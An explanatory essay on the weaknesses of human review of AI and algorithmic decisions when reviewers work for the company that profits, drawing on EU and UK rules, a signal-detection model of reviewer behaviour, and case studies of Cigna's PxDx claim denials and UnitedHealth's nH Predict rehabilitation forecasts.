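# Human oversight of AI when the reviewer works for the company that profits

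## What a reviewer of AI decisions does and what the employer controls

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks an AI system's decisions, or whether the system is safe to release, and can accept or object. Insurers, welfare offices, banks and social media companies employ people to do this, and so do the companies that build the most capable AI models. The reviewer usually works, directly or through a contractor, for the organisation that uses or sells the system, and that organisation often makes or saves money when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. The number of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on skill and partly on conditions the employer sets.

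A missed error is a wrong decision or unsafe product that the reviewer lets through. A false flag is an objection to something that was correct or safe. An override is a decision by the reviewer to reject the system's recommendation. The favoured outcome is whichever decision earns or saves the employer money.

### Why the law asks for a human

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of 27 July 2026, providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a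 machine's output without checking it.

A companion provision, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. Neither article caps a reviewer's caseload, regulates the reviewer's pay or requires the reviewer to come from outside the organisation.

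Neither one is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this part of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Article 14 also concerns high-risk systems in use. The Act deals with general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter, so Article 14 does not require a human check before an AI company releases its next model.

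Data-protection law addressed human review before the AI Act did. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which raises the question of how much human involvement is enough. In its *Human review* guidance, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks for reviewers with the authority and independence to challenge decisions, a manageable caseload, a log of overrides with reasons, and reporting lines that let reviewers influence senior management. That is more than the AI Act requires, but it is independence within the organisation. It falls well short of structural independence, in which the reviewed party does not choose, pay, dismiss, time or silence the reviewer.

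The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, goes furthest on working conditions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which offers practical advice and no legal interpretation, recommends stable contracts, fair wages and enough time for each review. It adds that reviewers can act freely only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. It builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024), which sets four conditions for effective oversight: the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. The EDPS observes that these intentions depend partly on time pressure, cost limits and profit targets.

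### Whether people catch the errors

All of this assumes that a person in the right position will notice when the machine is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines this assumption in 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that a human keeps discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

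Green's first finding is that the evidence does not support these policies. People defer to automated systems when they should not. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. People also wrongly override these systems. Judges in several American jurisdictions rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Green's second finding is that requiring a human check that does not work gives false comfort about flawed algorithms and shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the employee who does the check.

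Green's evidence dates from 2021 or earlier and is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. The policies also have a gap, because none of the three components Green draws from the seven "meaningful" documents concerns who employs the reviewer. The components are that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and weighs other information.

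More recent work still doesn't support the assumption, though it suggests that human reviewers are not always rubber stamps. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both AIs at the same rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more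 money. The generic AI still pushed their choices against women and Italians, even though they often overrode it.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems fair, although the AI was a small statistical model and reviewers earned nothing extra for catching discrimination.

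The EDPS also cites the study for the finding that staff put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This finding comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, who saw their role as representing their employer's perspective. It is suggestive, but the experiment did not test it.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more cautious than Green about what is known. They write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood", but that oversight clearly fails easily. At worst, they write, it leaves people responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so. They list organisational factors, including the time and resources available, among those that matter.

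### Job, pay and time

"Organisational factors" is a broad label worth breaking up, because an employer controls the reviewer's job, pay and time by different means.

The employer controls hiring and dismissal, and also decides what question the reviewer has to answer and whether an objection can stop a decision. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

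An employer can pay a reviewer a flat salary, which is only loosely tied to the employer's fortunes, or make pay depend on what the reviewer finds or saves (contingent pay). Targets have a similar effect when a bonus or a good appraisal depends on meeting them. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare records between 2016 and 2019, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices before they went out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that performance targets favoured the volume of notices over their accuracy, and that many staff processed them without proper review. The employer was a government, so the problem can also arise in organisations without shareholders.

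Time is the simplest of the three. It includes the minutes per case, the cases per day, and any quota that rewards or requires a given number of cases. In an extreme example, doctors at the American insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial in a batch.

In practice, employers combine these controls. A quota limits the time per case, for example, but employers usually enforce it through pay or the threat of dismissal. Each control still needs a different remedy. Doubling the minutes per case won't protect a reviewer whose manager punishes objections, and a reviewer who gets ten seconds per case will still have too little time if the work moves to an outside firm. Observing one workplace seldom shows which control caused the harm, so experiments that randomly assign auditors to the firms they inspect are very useful.

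Whether a reviewer is under pressure to accept or override an AI's decision depends on which outcome profits the employer. In utilization review, an insurer checks whether care is medically necessary and will be paid for, and it saves money when its doctor accepts a recommended denial. An AI company likewise gains when its reviewer accepts a release, though an error missed there endangers many people rather than leaving one patient without treatment. If the insurer's software recommended payment instead, the insurer would gain from an override, and a reviewer who overrode often would look independent while serving the employer's interest.

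### A model of the reviewer's choice

Signal detection theory, a statistical method for describing how people pick out faint signals from noise, can separate a reviewer's skill at spotting problems from their willingness to report them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

Each case leaves the reviewer with some overall impression that something is wrong, which we can write as a number x. Correct cases produce values of x scattered around 0, following the normal distribution N(0,1). Errors produce values scattered around d, following N(d,1). The larger d is, the better the reviewer can tell errors from correct cases. The reviewer objects whenever x exceeds a threshold c. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point), then:

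- share of errors caught = 1 − Φ(c − d)
- share of correct cases flagged = 1 − Φ(c)

Raising c cuts false flags and also lets more errors through. Only a larger d improves both at once.

Where should c sit? Let p be the share of cases that are errors. At any x, the likelihood ratio says how much more probable that impression is if the case is an error than if it is correct; here it equals exp(dx − d²/2). Objecting is worthwhile once this ratio exceeds

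β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a missed error).

Taking logarithms turns that into a threshold: c = d/2 + ln(β)/d. Rare errors push it up, and costly missed errors pull it down.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases contain errors, so that (1 − p)/p is 19, and the public regards a missed error as 19 times as bad as a false flag. Then β is 1, and the best threshold for a reviewer with d = 2 is c = 1. The table shows that reviewer's results and how they change when haste halves d or when pressure not to object raises c.

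| Reviewer | d | c | Errors caught (of 50) | False flags (of 950) | Total objections | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 1 | 42 | 151 | 193 | 22% |
| Hurried | 1 | 1 | 25 | 151 | 176 | 14% |
| Pressured | 2 | 2 | 25 | 22 | 47 | 53% |

The hurried reviewer and the pressured reviewer miss the same number of errors. The pressured reviewer can see errors as well as the careful reviewer can, but wants stronger evidence before speaking up.

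An honest reviewer could still use a threshold of 2, which is the best choice for somebody who treats a missed error as about 2.6 times as bad as a false flag, instead of 19 times. An employee could easily weigh the two that way, because a false flag annoys a manager today, whereas a missed error affects a stranger and the reviewer may never hear about it.

The problem can be worse than the formula suggests, because an employer who loses money on every objection may also dislike justified ones. Suppose the employee loses k for each objection, right or wrong, and an average of m for each missed error, after allowing for the chance that nobody discovers it. The cost ratio in β then becomes k/(m − k). As k approaches m, the threshold rises without limit, and once k exceeds m, the employee does best never to object, however obvious the error.

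### Telling haste from pressure in the records

Most organisations can count overrides. In the example, the careful reviewer overrides the AI in 19.3% of cases, the hurried one in 17.6% and the pressured one in 4.7%. An auditor who looked only at these rates would worry about the pressured reviewer but not the hurried one, although both let 25 errors pass.

A low override rate can also have several explanations. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that police officers followed Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system or been afraid to overrule it, or the system may usually be right. If it were wrong in only 1% of cases, a careful reviewer who weighed the consequences for the public would object in about 4% of all cases.

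A back-check, a second and independent examination of a random sample of cases, can distinguish between the explanations, but only if it includes cases the reviewer objected to. Errors make up 3.0% of the cases the hurried reviewer accepts and 2.6% of those the pressured reviewer accepts. A sample of 200 accepted cases would therefore turn up about six errors in one office and five in the other, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. The objections differ far more, with 14% right in the hurried office and 53% in the pressured one. A reviewer who rarely objects, and is usually right when objecting, is probably holding back.

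Planting errors is another way to test reviewers. Threat Image Projection, an airport security program, inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images and records whether the screener reacts. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. These tests measure the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which is half in both offices here. Comparing that share with the override rate on ordinary cases then shows whether reviewers have trouble telling right decisions from wrong ones or need too much evidence before they override.

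### Where the model is too simple

A reviewer's skill and willingness to object are not really independent. A reviewer who has learned that objections go nowhere will probably stop reading closely, so pressure lowers d as well as raising c. Haste can move the threshold too. A hurried reviewer who kept the public's interests in mind ought to become more suspicious, dropping c to 0.5 and objecting 328 times to catch 35 errors. Few employers with a throughput quota would welcome that, and the quota itself discourages it, since an objection normally takes longer than an acceptance. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, which makes overrides easier to audit but also more work to make.

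The equations also leave out the AI's recommendation. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The AI's answer had changed how they read the image, so d was smallest in the cases where the reviewer was needed. Reviewers also tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare.

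The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an error. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study objected often, but partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred. They followed fair and unfair advice at the same rate, so if discrimination is the error to catch, their d looks close to zero, and it is not obvious that more time or courage would have raised it. People can also honestly disagree about medical necessity, so a back-checker's verdict on it is more a second opinion than a fact.

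Finally, estimating a reviewer's threshold requires many similar cases. An insurer has thousands. An AI company decides only a handful of times a year whether to release a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Each decision is about a different system, and the company may not learn for months whether it was a mistake. Nobody can make the estimate from so few and such different cases, so an outsider has to judge the check by who can dismiss the reviewer, what the reviewer risks by objecting, and how many days the reviewer had.

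## Cigna: doctors who signed denials in batches

American health insurers have long worked under a rule that resembles newer rules for human oversight of AI. In many states, a nurse or a computer can approve a claim, but an insurer may not reject one on medical grounds until a doctor has reviewed it. The doctor is supposed to catch wrongful denials, even though the insurer usually prefers to deny claims.

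Insurers carry out utilization review either before treatment, as "prior authorization", or afterwards, when the bill arrives. The doctors who do it, called medical directors, are employed by the insurer. According to ProPublica, many states require them to have a medical licence but otherwise leave the choice to the insurer, so an anesthesiologist can overrule a patient's oncologist. Court testimony in a case involving the insurer Aetna put one medical director's load at up to 10,000 cases a year, or about 12 minutes each in a 2,000-hour working year, which is much slower than Cigna's method.

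### How PxDx works

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is Cigna's system for deciding whether to pay for certain cheap tests and treatments. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who had built something similar at UnitedHealthcare, developed it after Cigna brought him in to find savings in 2010. He told the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, for their investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), that denying a claim in the usual way takes a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars. When a test cost no more than that, Cigna was better off paying for it.

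Muney's team drew up a list pairing procedures with the diagnoses that, in Cigna's view, justify them. After a test, the doctor's office sends a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, and software checks whether that pair is on the list. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes into a queue for a medical director, who signs denials electronically in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The patient can then appeal, or the doctor's office can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code.

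Cigna objects to calling this system an algorithm, let alone AI, and the system is closer to a lookup table than to a modern AI model. The label matters little for oversight, since a person is signing off on a machine's output either way.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve test that costs a few hundred dollars, without looking at the patient's file. According to a company presentation from that year, officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They expected "a negative customer experience" and added the test anyway. In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, patients would appeal about 900 of the 17,800 denials, and nearly 17,000 would stand, whether or not they were correct.

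Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the few who appealed. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, stating in a letter signed by a medical director that the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer looked at his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

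### What the counts imply

The reporters worked from internal Cigna records, including a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each medical director, listed by name, had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these cases were all denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors handled more than 300,000 of them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person.

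The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month. At 1.2 seconds each, that would take 20 hours. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, and the investigation doesn't explain how the company timed the reviews. But even a doctor who spent 160 hours that month on these claims alone would have had an average of only 9.6 seconds for each. The former doctor who described clicking and submitting gave a rate of 50 claims in 10 seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

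Three medical directors together denied about 264,000 claims in two months. If the company-wide total covers the same two months, those three made most of Cigna's PxDx denials in that period.

Muney acknowledged that Cigna would have had to hire many more medical directors to review each rejection by hand. Cigna allowed four minutes for a prior authorization, according to its internal records from early 2022. At that pace, 300,000 reviews would take 20,000 hours, enough to keep about 62 doctors busy full time for both months. These denials were worth issuing only because doctors could sign them quickly. A real review of each one would often have cost Cigna more than paying the claim.

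More time alone would not have helped much, though. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions in a later lawsuit, Cigna wrote that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". The software had already compared the codes with the policy. A doctor checking again could confirm the mismatch, but could rarely discover that the patient had a good reason for the test. In the model of haste and pressure, such a reviewer has a d near zero even without hurrying. The outside reviewer in van Terheyden's case could find the error because they had the medical record.

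### Cigna's reply

Cigna rejects almost all of this. On a web page of "key facts", it describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the system, and that the rest make up less than 1% of all the claims it receives. It also says that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment and doctors in its network should not bill patients for denied claims. An office that used the wrong code can correct it and get paid, according to the company. Cigna adds that Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, also denies claims whose diagnosis codes don't fit its guidelines, without offering a conversation with a doctor.

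The percentages are compatible with the leaked counts. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, the software approved another 4.7 million in the same two months, so PxDx probably did lead to quick payment for most doctors' offices. But those approvals don't show how much care went into the 6% that were denied. Speed also can't explain why Cigna added the nerve test to the list, because it was already paying all of those claims without review and the change could only slow or stop payments.

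Cigna also writes that it "does not profit by denying claims – period", because the savings go to its clients, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny. This is a fair point about employers who pay for their workers' claims themselves and hire Cigna to run the plan, but it is less convincing for the coverage Cigna sells as an insurer, where Cigna pays the claims. Muney, who defends the system, said it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and was certain it had helped the company's profits.

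The leaked records are good evidence of how many denials each doctor signed, and the 2014 presentation is good evidence of why Cigna extended the list. But the records settle less than either side suggests, because they don't show how many denials were wrong. Many may have been correct, since research discourages routine vitamin D testing and Muney said the system was meant to stop unneeded or harmful care. Checking that would require comparing a random sample of PxDx denials with the patients' files. Appeals can't replace this check, because few people appeal and those who do probably have better cases than average. The reversal rates that critics cite against nH Predict, a forecasting tool in private Medicare plans, have the same problem.

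### Debby Day and the productivity dashboard

PxDx covered only cheap procedures. For expensive drugs, surgery and hospital stays, Cigna's medical directors looked at individual cases, but the company counted those cases too. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) is about Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna from 2005 to 2022.

Day was willing to deny coverage. Early on, she noticed doctors prescribing a costly immune treatment to patients it couldn't help, and wrote a policy that by her account saved Cigna millions and earned her bonuses and stock options. In her last years she reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. She checked their work closely and found mistakes. In one file, a nurse had recommended denying a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip. In another, the nurse had entered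 the mother's name instead of her newborn's.

Every month Cigna sent more than 70 medical directors a spreadsheet that one manager called the "productivity dashboard". It showed how many cases each director had handled and a "handle time" for every type of case. In early 2022 the handle time was four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five for most drug requests and four and a half for a hospital discharge. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, while Day and others understood them as maximums.

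The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage score. Cigna wouldn't explain it, so the reporters worked out a formula:

score = (cases handled × handle time for each type) / time worked

The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors exactly, and came within two percentage points for all but one of the others. Cigna said the formula might be wrong but didn't say how. A doctor who spends a 160-hour month on prior authorizations needs to handle 2,400 cases to score 100%. To score 70%, she needs 1,680, which allows 5.7 minutes per case. If she averages eight minutes, she scores 50%. The formula doesn't count caught errors or wrongful denials.

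In February 2019 Day's boss wrote to her that transaction volume, a metric similar to the score, was among the factors "we use to determine merit raises, bonus" and stock awards. In October 2020 Cigna put her on a performance improvement plan. She had to raise her score to at least 70%, slightly below the median for her colleagues, or risk dismissal. She appealed to human resources, which replied that her supervisor had metrics "he must hold everyone to". Day didn't change how she worked, and Cigna didn't fire her. She took months of leave with depression and retired in 2022.

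Day said the quickest way for doctors to improve their scores was to deny requests. The nurse had already written the wording for a denial, so the doctor could paste it in and move on. Day and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close". To overrule the nurse, the doctor had to read the file and might have to look up studies. Cigna replied that Day's claim "makes no sense" because approving everything would be far quicker, while a denial may require a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and a call to the patient's doctor.

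Cigna would be right about a doctor who started with an empty form, because the throughput quota itself didn't favor approving or denying. But nurses could approve claims themselves, so the medical directors mostly saw cases that nurses hadn't approved, many with a denial already drafted. Agreeing with the nurse was usually the fastest way to finish these cases, so the quota favored denials in practice. Another former medical director independently described the same shortcut. Cigna could test this by comparing the time its doctors spent on approvals and denials, but it has published no such comparison.

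The company's other replies are harder to reconcile with the documents. It called Day a "disgruntled former employee", said it forbids rubber-stamping, and said medical directors' pay does not depend on denials or handle time. It said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and not to evaluate doctors, but later added that managers might discuss the figures with an outlier. Day's performance plan went well beyond a discussion, and her boss's email tied volume to pay. Still, the evidence is mostly one doctor's experience, supported by two former colleagues. It shows that a medical director could get into serious trouble for being slow, but nobody has measured how many more wrongful denials the faster doctors let through. Day asked how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, and says nobody would tell her.

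### The lawsuits and the inquiries

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in California in July 2023. The case depends partly on a promise in their health plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because, by the patients' own account, doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed. He wrote in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the plan's wording plainly rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm and having a medical director push the button.

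The judge clearly rejected rubber-stamp reviews, but at this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button. He also dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients had no evidence against a Cigna medical officer's statement that PxDx had never been used on their claims, and they dropped out of the dispute over PxDx. Patients can find it hard to know how an insurer reached a decision, although Cigna says its PxDx letters give the reason.

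Two claims remained, one that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and one under California's unfair competition law. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary, and that it had denied services to two of the remaining patients after such a review. It denied that this broke the law.

The case is still far from a verdict. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), in which both sides asked for more time, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and several of its witnesses had testified. The documents could show how long the doctors spent on the denials. A similar suit in Connecticut is sharing the testimony. The patients were due to ask on 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Under the proposed timetable, the two sides will file arguments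 about that request until March 2027, and the trial date is 30 November 2027.

A congressional committee and the US Department of Labor both opened inquiries after the 2023 investigation, and the department was still examining such practices in April 2024. According to HealthLeaders, Timothy Hauser, a senior department official, later told a reporter that it was looking into whether insurers' doctors review cases in a "fair and dispassionate" way, but he was speaking about mental health coverage. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a published finding on PxDx.

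### Conflict of interest, pay and quotas

American law allows an insurer to rule on claims that it would have to pay itself. The leading case is *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008). Wanda Glenn had a heart condition and claimed disability benefits through her employer, Sears. MetLife encouraged her to tell the government that she couldn't work, then denied her benefits, saying she could. The Supreme Court held that a company that both evaluates and pays claims has a conflict of interest, and that judges must weigh the conflict as one factor in deciding whether a denial was an abuse of discretion.

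Under *Glenn*, the weight a court gives an insurer's conflict of interest depends on the company's conduct. The conflict counts for more if the company has a history of biased decisions, and for less, perhaps nothing, if it separates its claims staff from its finances or penalises inaccurate decisions no matter whom they benefit. A dashboard like the one Day described would do little to help Cigna here, because it didn't measure accuracy. But *Glenn* applies only once a patient has sued, and few people will sue over a $350 test. It also has less force where an employer funds the plan and Cigna only runs it.

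Federal rules under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bar most health plans from hiring, paying, promoting or dismissing claims reviewers according to how likely they are to support denials. An insurer therefore can't offer a bonus for each denial, but it can offer one for each decision, and the wording of the rules doesn't prevent a manager from dismissing a doctor who is too slow. A patient would have to prove that the insurer rewarded speed because speed produced denials, which would be very hard to do from outside the company.

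California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an algorithm wouldn't help it here, because PxDx is a software tool. Signing denials based on codes alone also seems incompatible with the law. However, the law doesn't cover the denials in the California lawsuit, which were issued before it took effect, and state insurance law largely doesn't apply to plans that employers fund themselves.

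None of these rules limits how many cases a doctor may decide in a day. SB 1120 comes closest because it requires considering the patient's medical history, which no one can do in 9.6 seconds, but it sets no minimum time and doesn't regulate productivity scores. The only time limits California sets for utilization review are deadlines for the insurer to answer, which are needed because patients suffer when approvals are late. An insurer could comply by giving each doctor the full file, a denial drafted by a nurse and four minutes to decide, which is roughly what Day had.

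## Medicare: case managers held to an algorithm's forecast and contractors paid from savings

NaviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, scored its staff on how closely patients' time in rehabilitation matched an algorithm's forecast. This measure was closer to the decision itself than speed, which Cigna's dashboard used to score doctors.

NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. These plans covered about 31 million people in 2023. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each service, but it pays Medicare Advantage insurers a set amount per member and requires them to cover the same services, so an insurer gains when its members use less care. Rehabilitation in a nursing home is an obvious place to save, because traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of it after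 a three-day hospital stay, and nursing homes have a long record of keeping patients longer than necessary.

### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe nH Predict, NaviHealth's forecasting tool. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other illnesses, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar patients in a database of six million and estimates how much the patient will recover, how much therapy that will take and how many days the therapy will last. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated 17 days.

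The forecast reflects how long similar people stayed, which isn't the same as how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in medical algorithms, told the reporters that a stay also depends on family support, how accessible the patient's home is and whether the patient can afford to pay. If past patients left because their insurers stopped paying, the forecast includes those early exits. Even an accurate average is too short for people sicker than average. NaviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy when STAT investigated.

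### From forecast to cut-off

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from two managers, describes the official procedure. The case manager uses the forecast to plan the patient's discharge and help choose the date of the next review. On that date, the case manager collects records from the nursing home and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. As at Cigna, only a medical director can deny coverage. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 nurses and therapists for these reviews and prior authorization, along with 122 medical directors.

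After a denial, the patient has to leave, pay or appeal. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, faced this choice in 2019, when her insurer was a NaviHealth client and UnitedHealth did not yet own NaviHealth. The algorithm forecast that she would need 16.6 days of care. A NaviHealth medical director cited that forecast when concluding that she no longer qualified for care, and the insurer stopped paying on day 17. Her medical notes recorded that she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

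In principle, both the case manager and the medical director can correct a bad forecast. According to Ross and Herman, case managers complained internally in 2021 that doctors were overruling their recommendations to keep very sick patients in care, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document. If the supervisor was right, the doctor making the final decision could overrule the case managers, who knew the patients, without reading everything they had written.

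### The 1% target

In 2022, NaviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm had forecast, and in 2023 it cut the allowance to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients combined. If the algorithm allotted 10 patients a total of 100 days, they could stay for 101 at most. In that example the target sets only a maximum, so a case manager could end stays early and still meet it.

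One case manager had 27 patients on the day a reporter watched, and as many as 40 in another week. If each of the 27 had a forecast of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% allowance would be less than five days. A single patient who needed an extra week would exceed it, and the case manager could make up the difference only if other patients left early. Under the 2023 document, "short stays" counted, including those of patients who quickly went back to hospital, so a patient whose health collapsed on day 3 of a 17-day forecast would free 14 days for the others.

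The target would be hard to meet even if the forecasts were right on average. If patients' real needs varied around the forecast with a standard deviation of six days, and 48 patients finished their stays each month (about what a list of 27 patients would produce), the average need in a given month would typically differ from the forecast by 0.87 days, or 5%. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the right number of days would exceed the 1% ceiling by chance in about 42% of months, or 28% with the 3% allowance.

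An agreement target like this one discourages the corrections that the reviewer is there to make. A case manager improves on the algorithm only by noticing patients who differ from the forecast, but every extension counts against the target whether or not the patient needs it. In the earlier model of the reviewer's choice, this is a penalty k for each objection, right or wrong. The target's effects could also be hard to detect. If NaviHealth adds these shortened stays to its database, later forecasts will be shorter too, and they will look accurate because staff kept stays close to them.

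Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, said her supervisor tracked her patients' appeals, told her there were too many, and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. Appeals might have given case managers a reason to worry about ending coverage too soon, but Lynch understood her supervisor to mean that she should have explained the forecast better.

NaviHealth fired Lynch in 2023. She said it was for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Other former case managers described the risk of discipline. The internal documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but the evidence about how managers enforced it comes from a few former employees, two of them anonymous. Nobody has measured how many days of necessary care patients lost.

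Until November 2023, NaviHealth also barred its front-line staff from approving certain requests for rehabilitation. For instance, they had to send most requests from permanent nursing home residents to a medical director. A current and a former employee said the doctors usually denied these requests. NaviHealth disputed that and said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor. It later let front-line staff approve many of them.

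### UnitedHealth's reply and the Lokken case

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is only a guide. The company told STAT that medical directors base denials on Medicare's rules, "not a tool or a performance goal". A spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several performance measures, missing it led supervisors to look into the reasons, and nobody applied it to an individual patient's care.

UnitedHealth may well be right that the software never denied care by itself. But the target applied to the case managers, whose approval could keep a patient's case from reaching a medical director. According to the company's sworn statements, until May 2023 staff also ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-home admission to a medical director. UnitedHealth says the doctors never relied on the forecast when they denied these requests. Outsiders can't easily check that claim,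 and people find it difficult to ignore a number they have already seen.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the coverage decisions, as UnitedHealth had promised its members.

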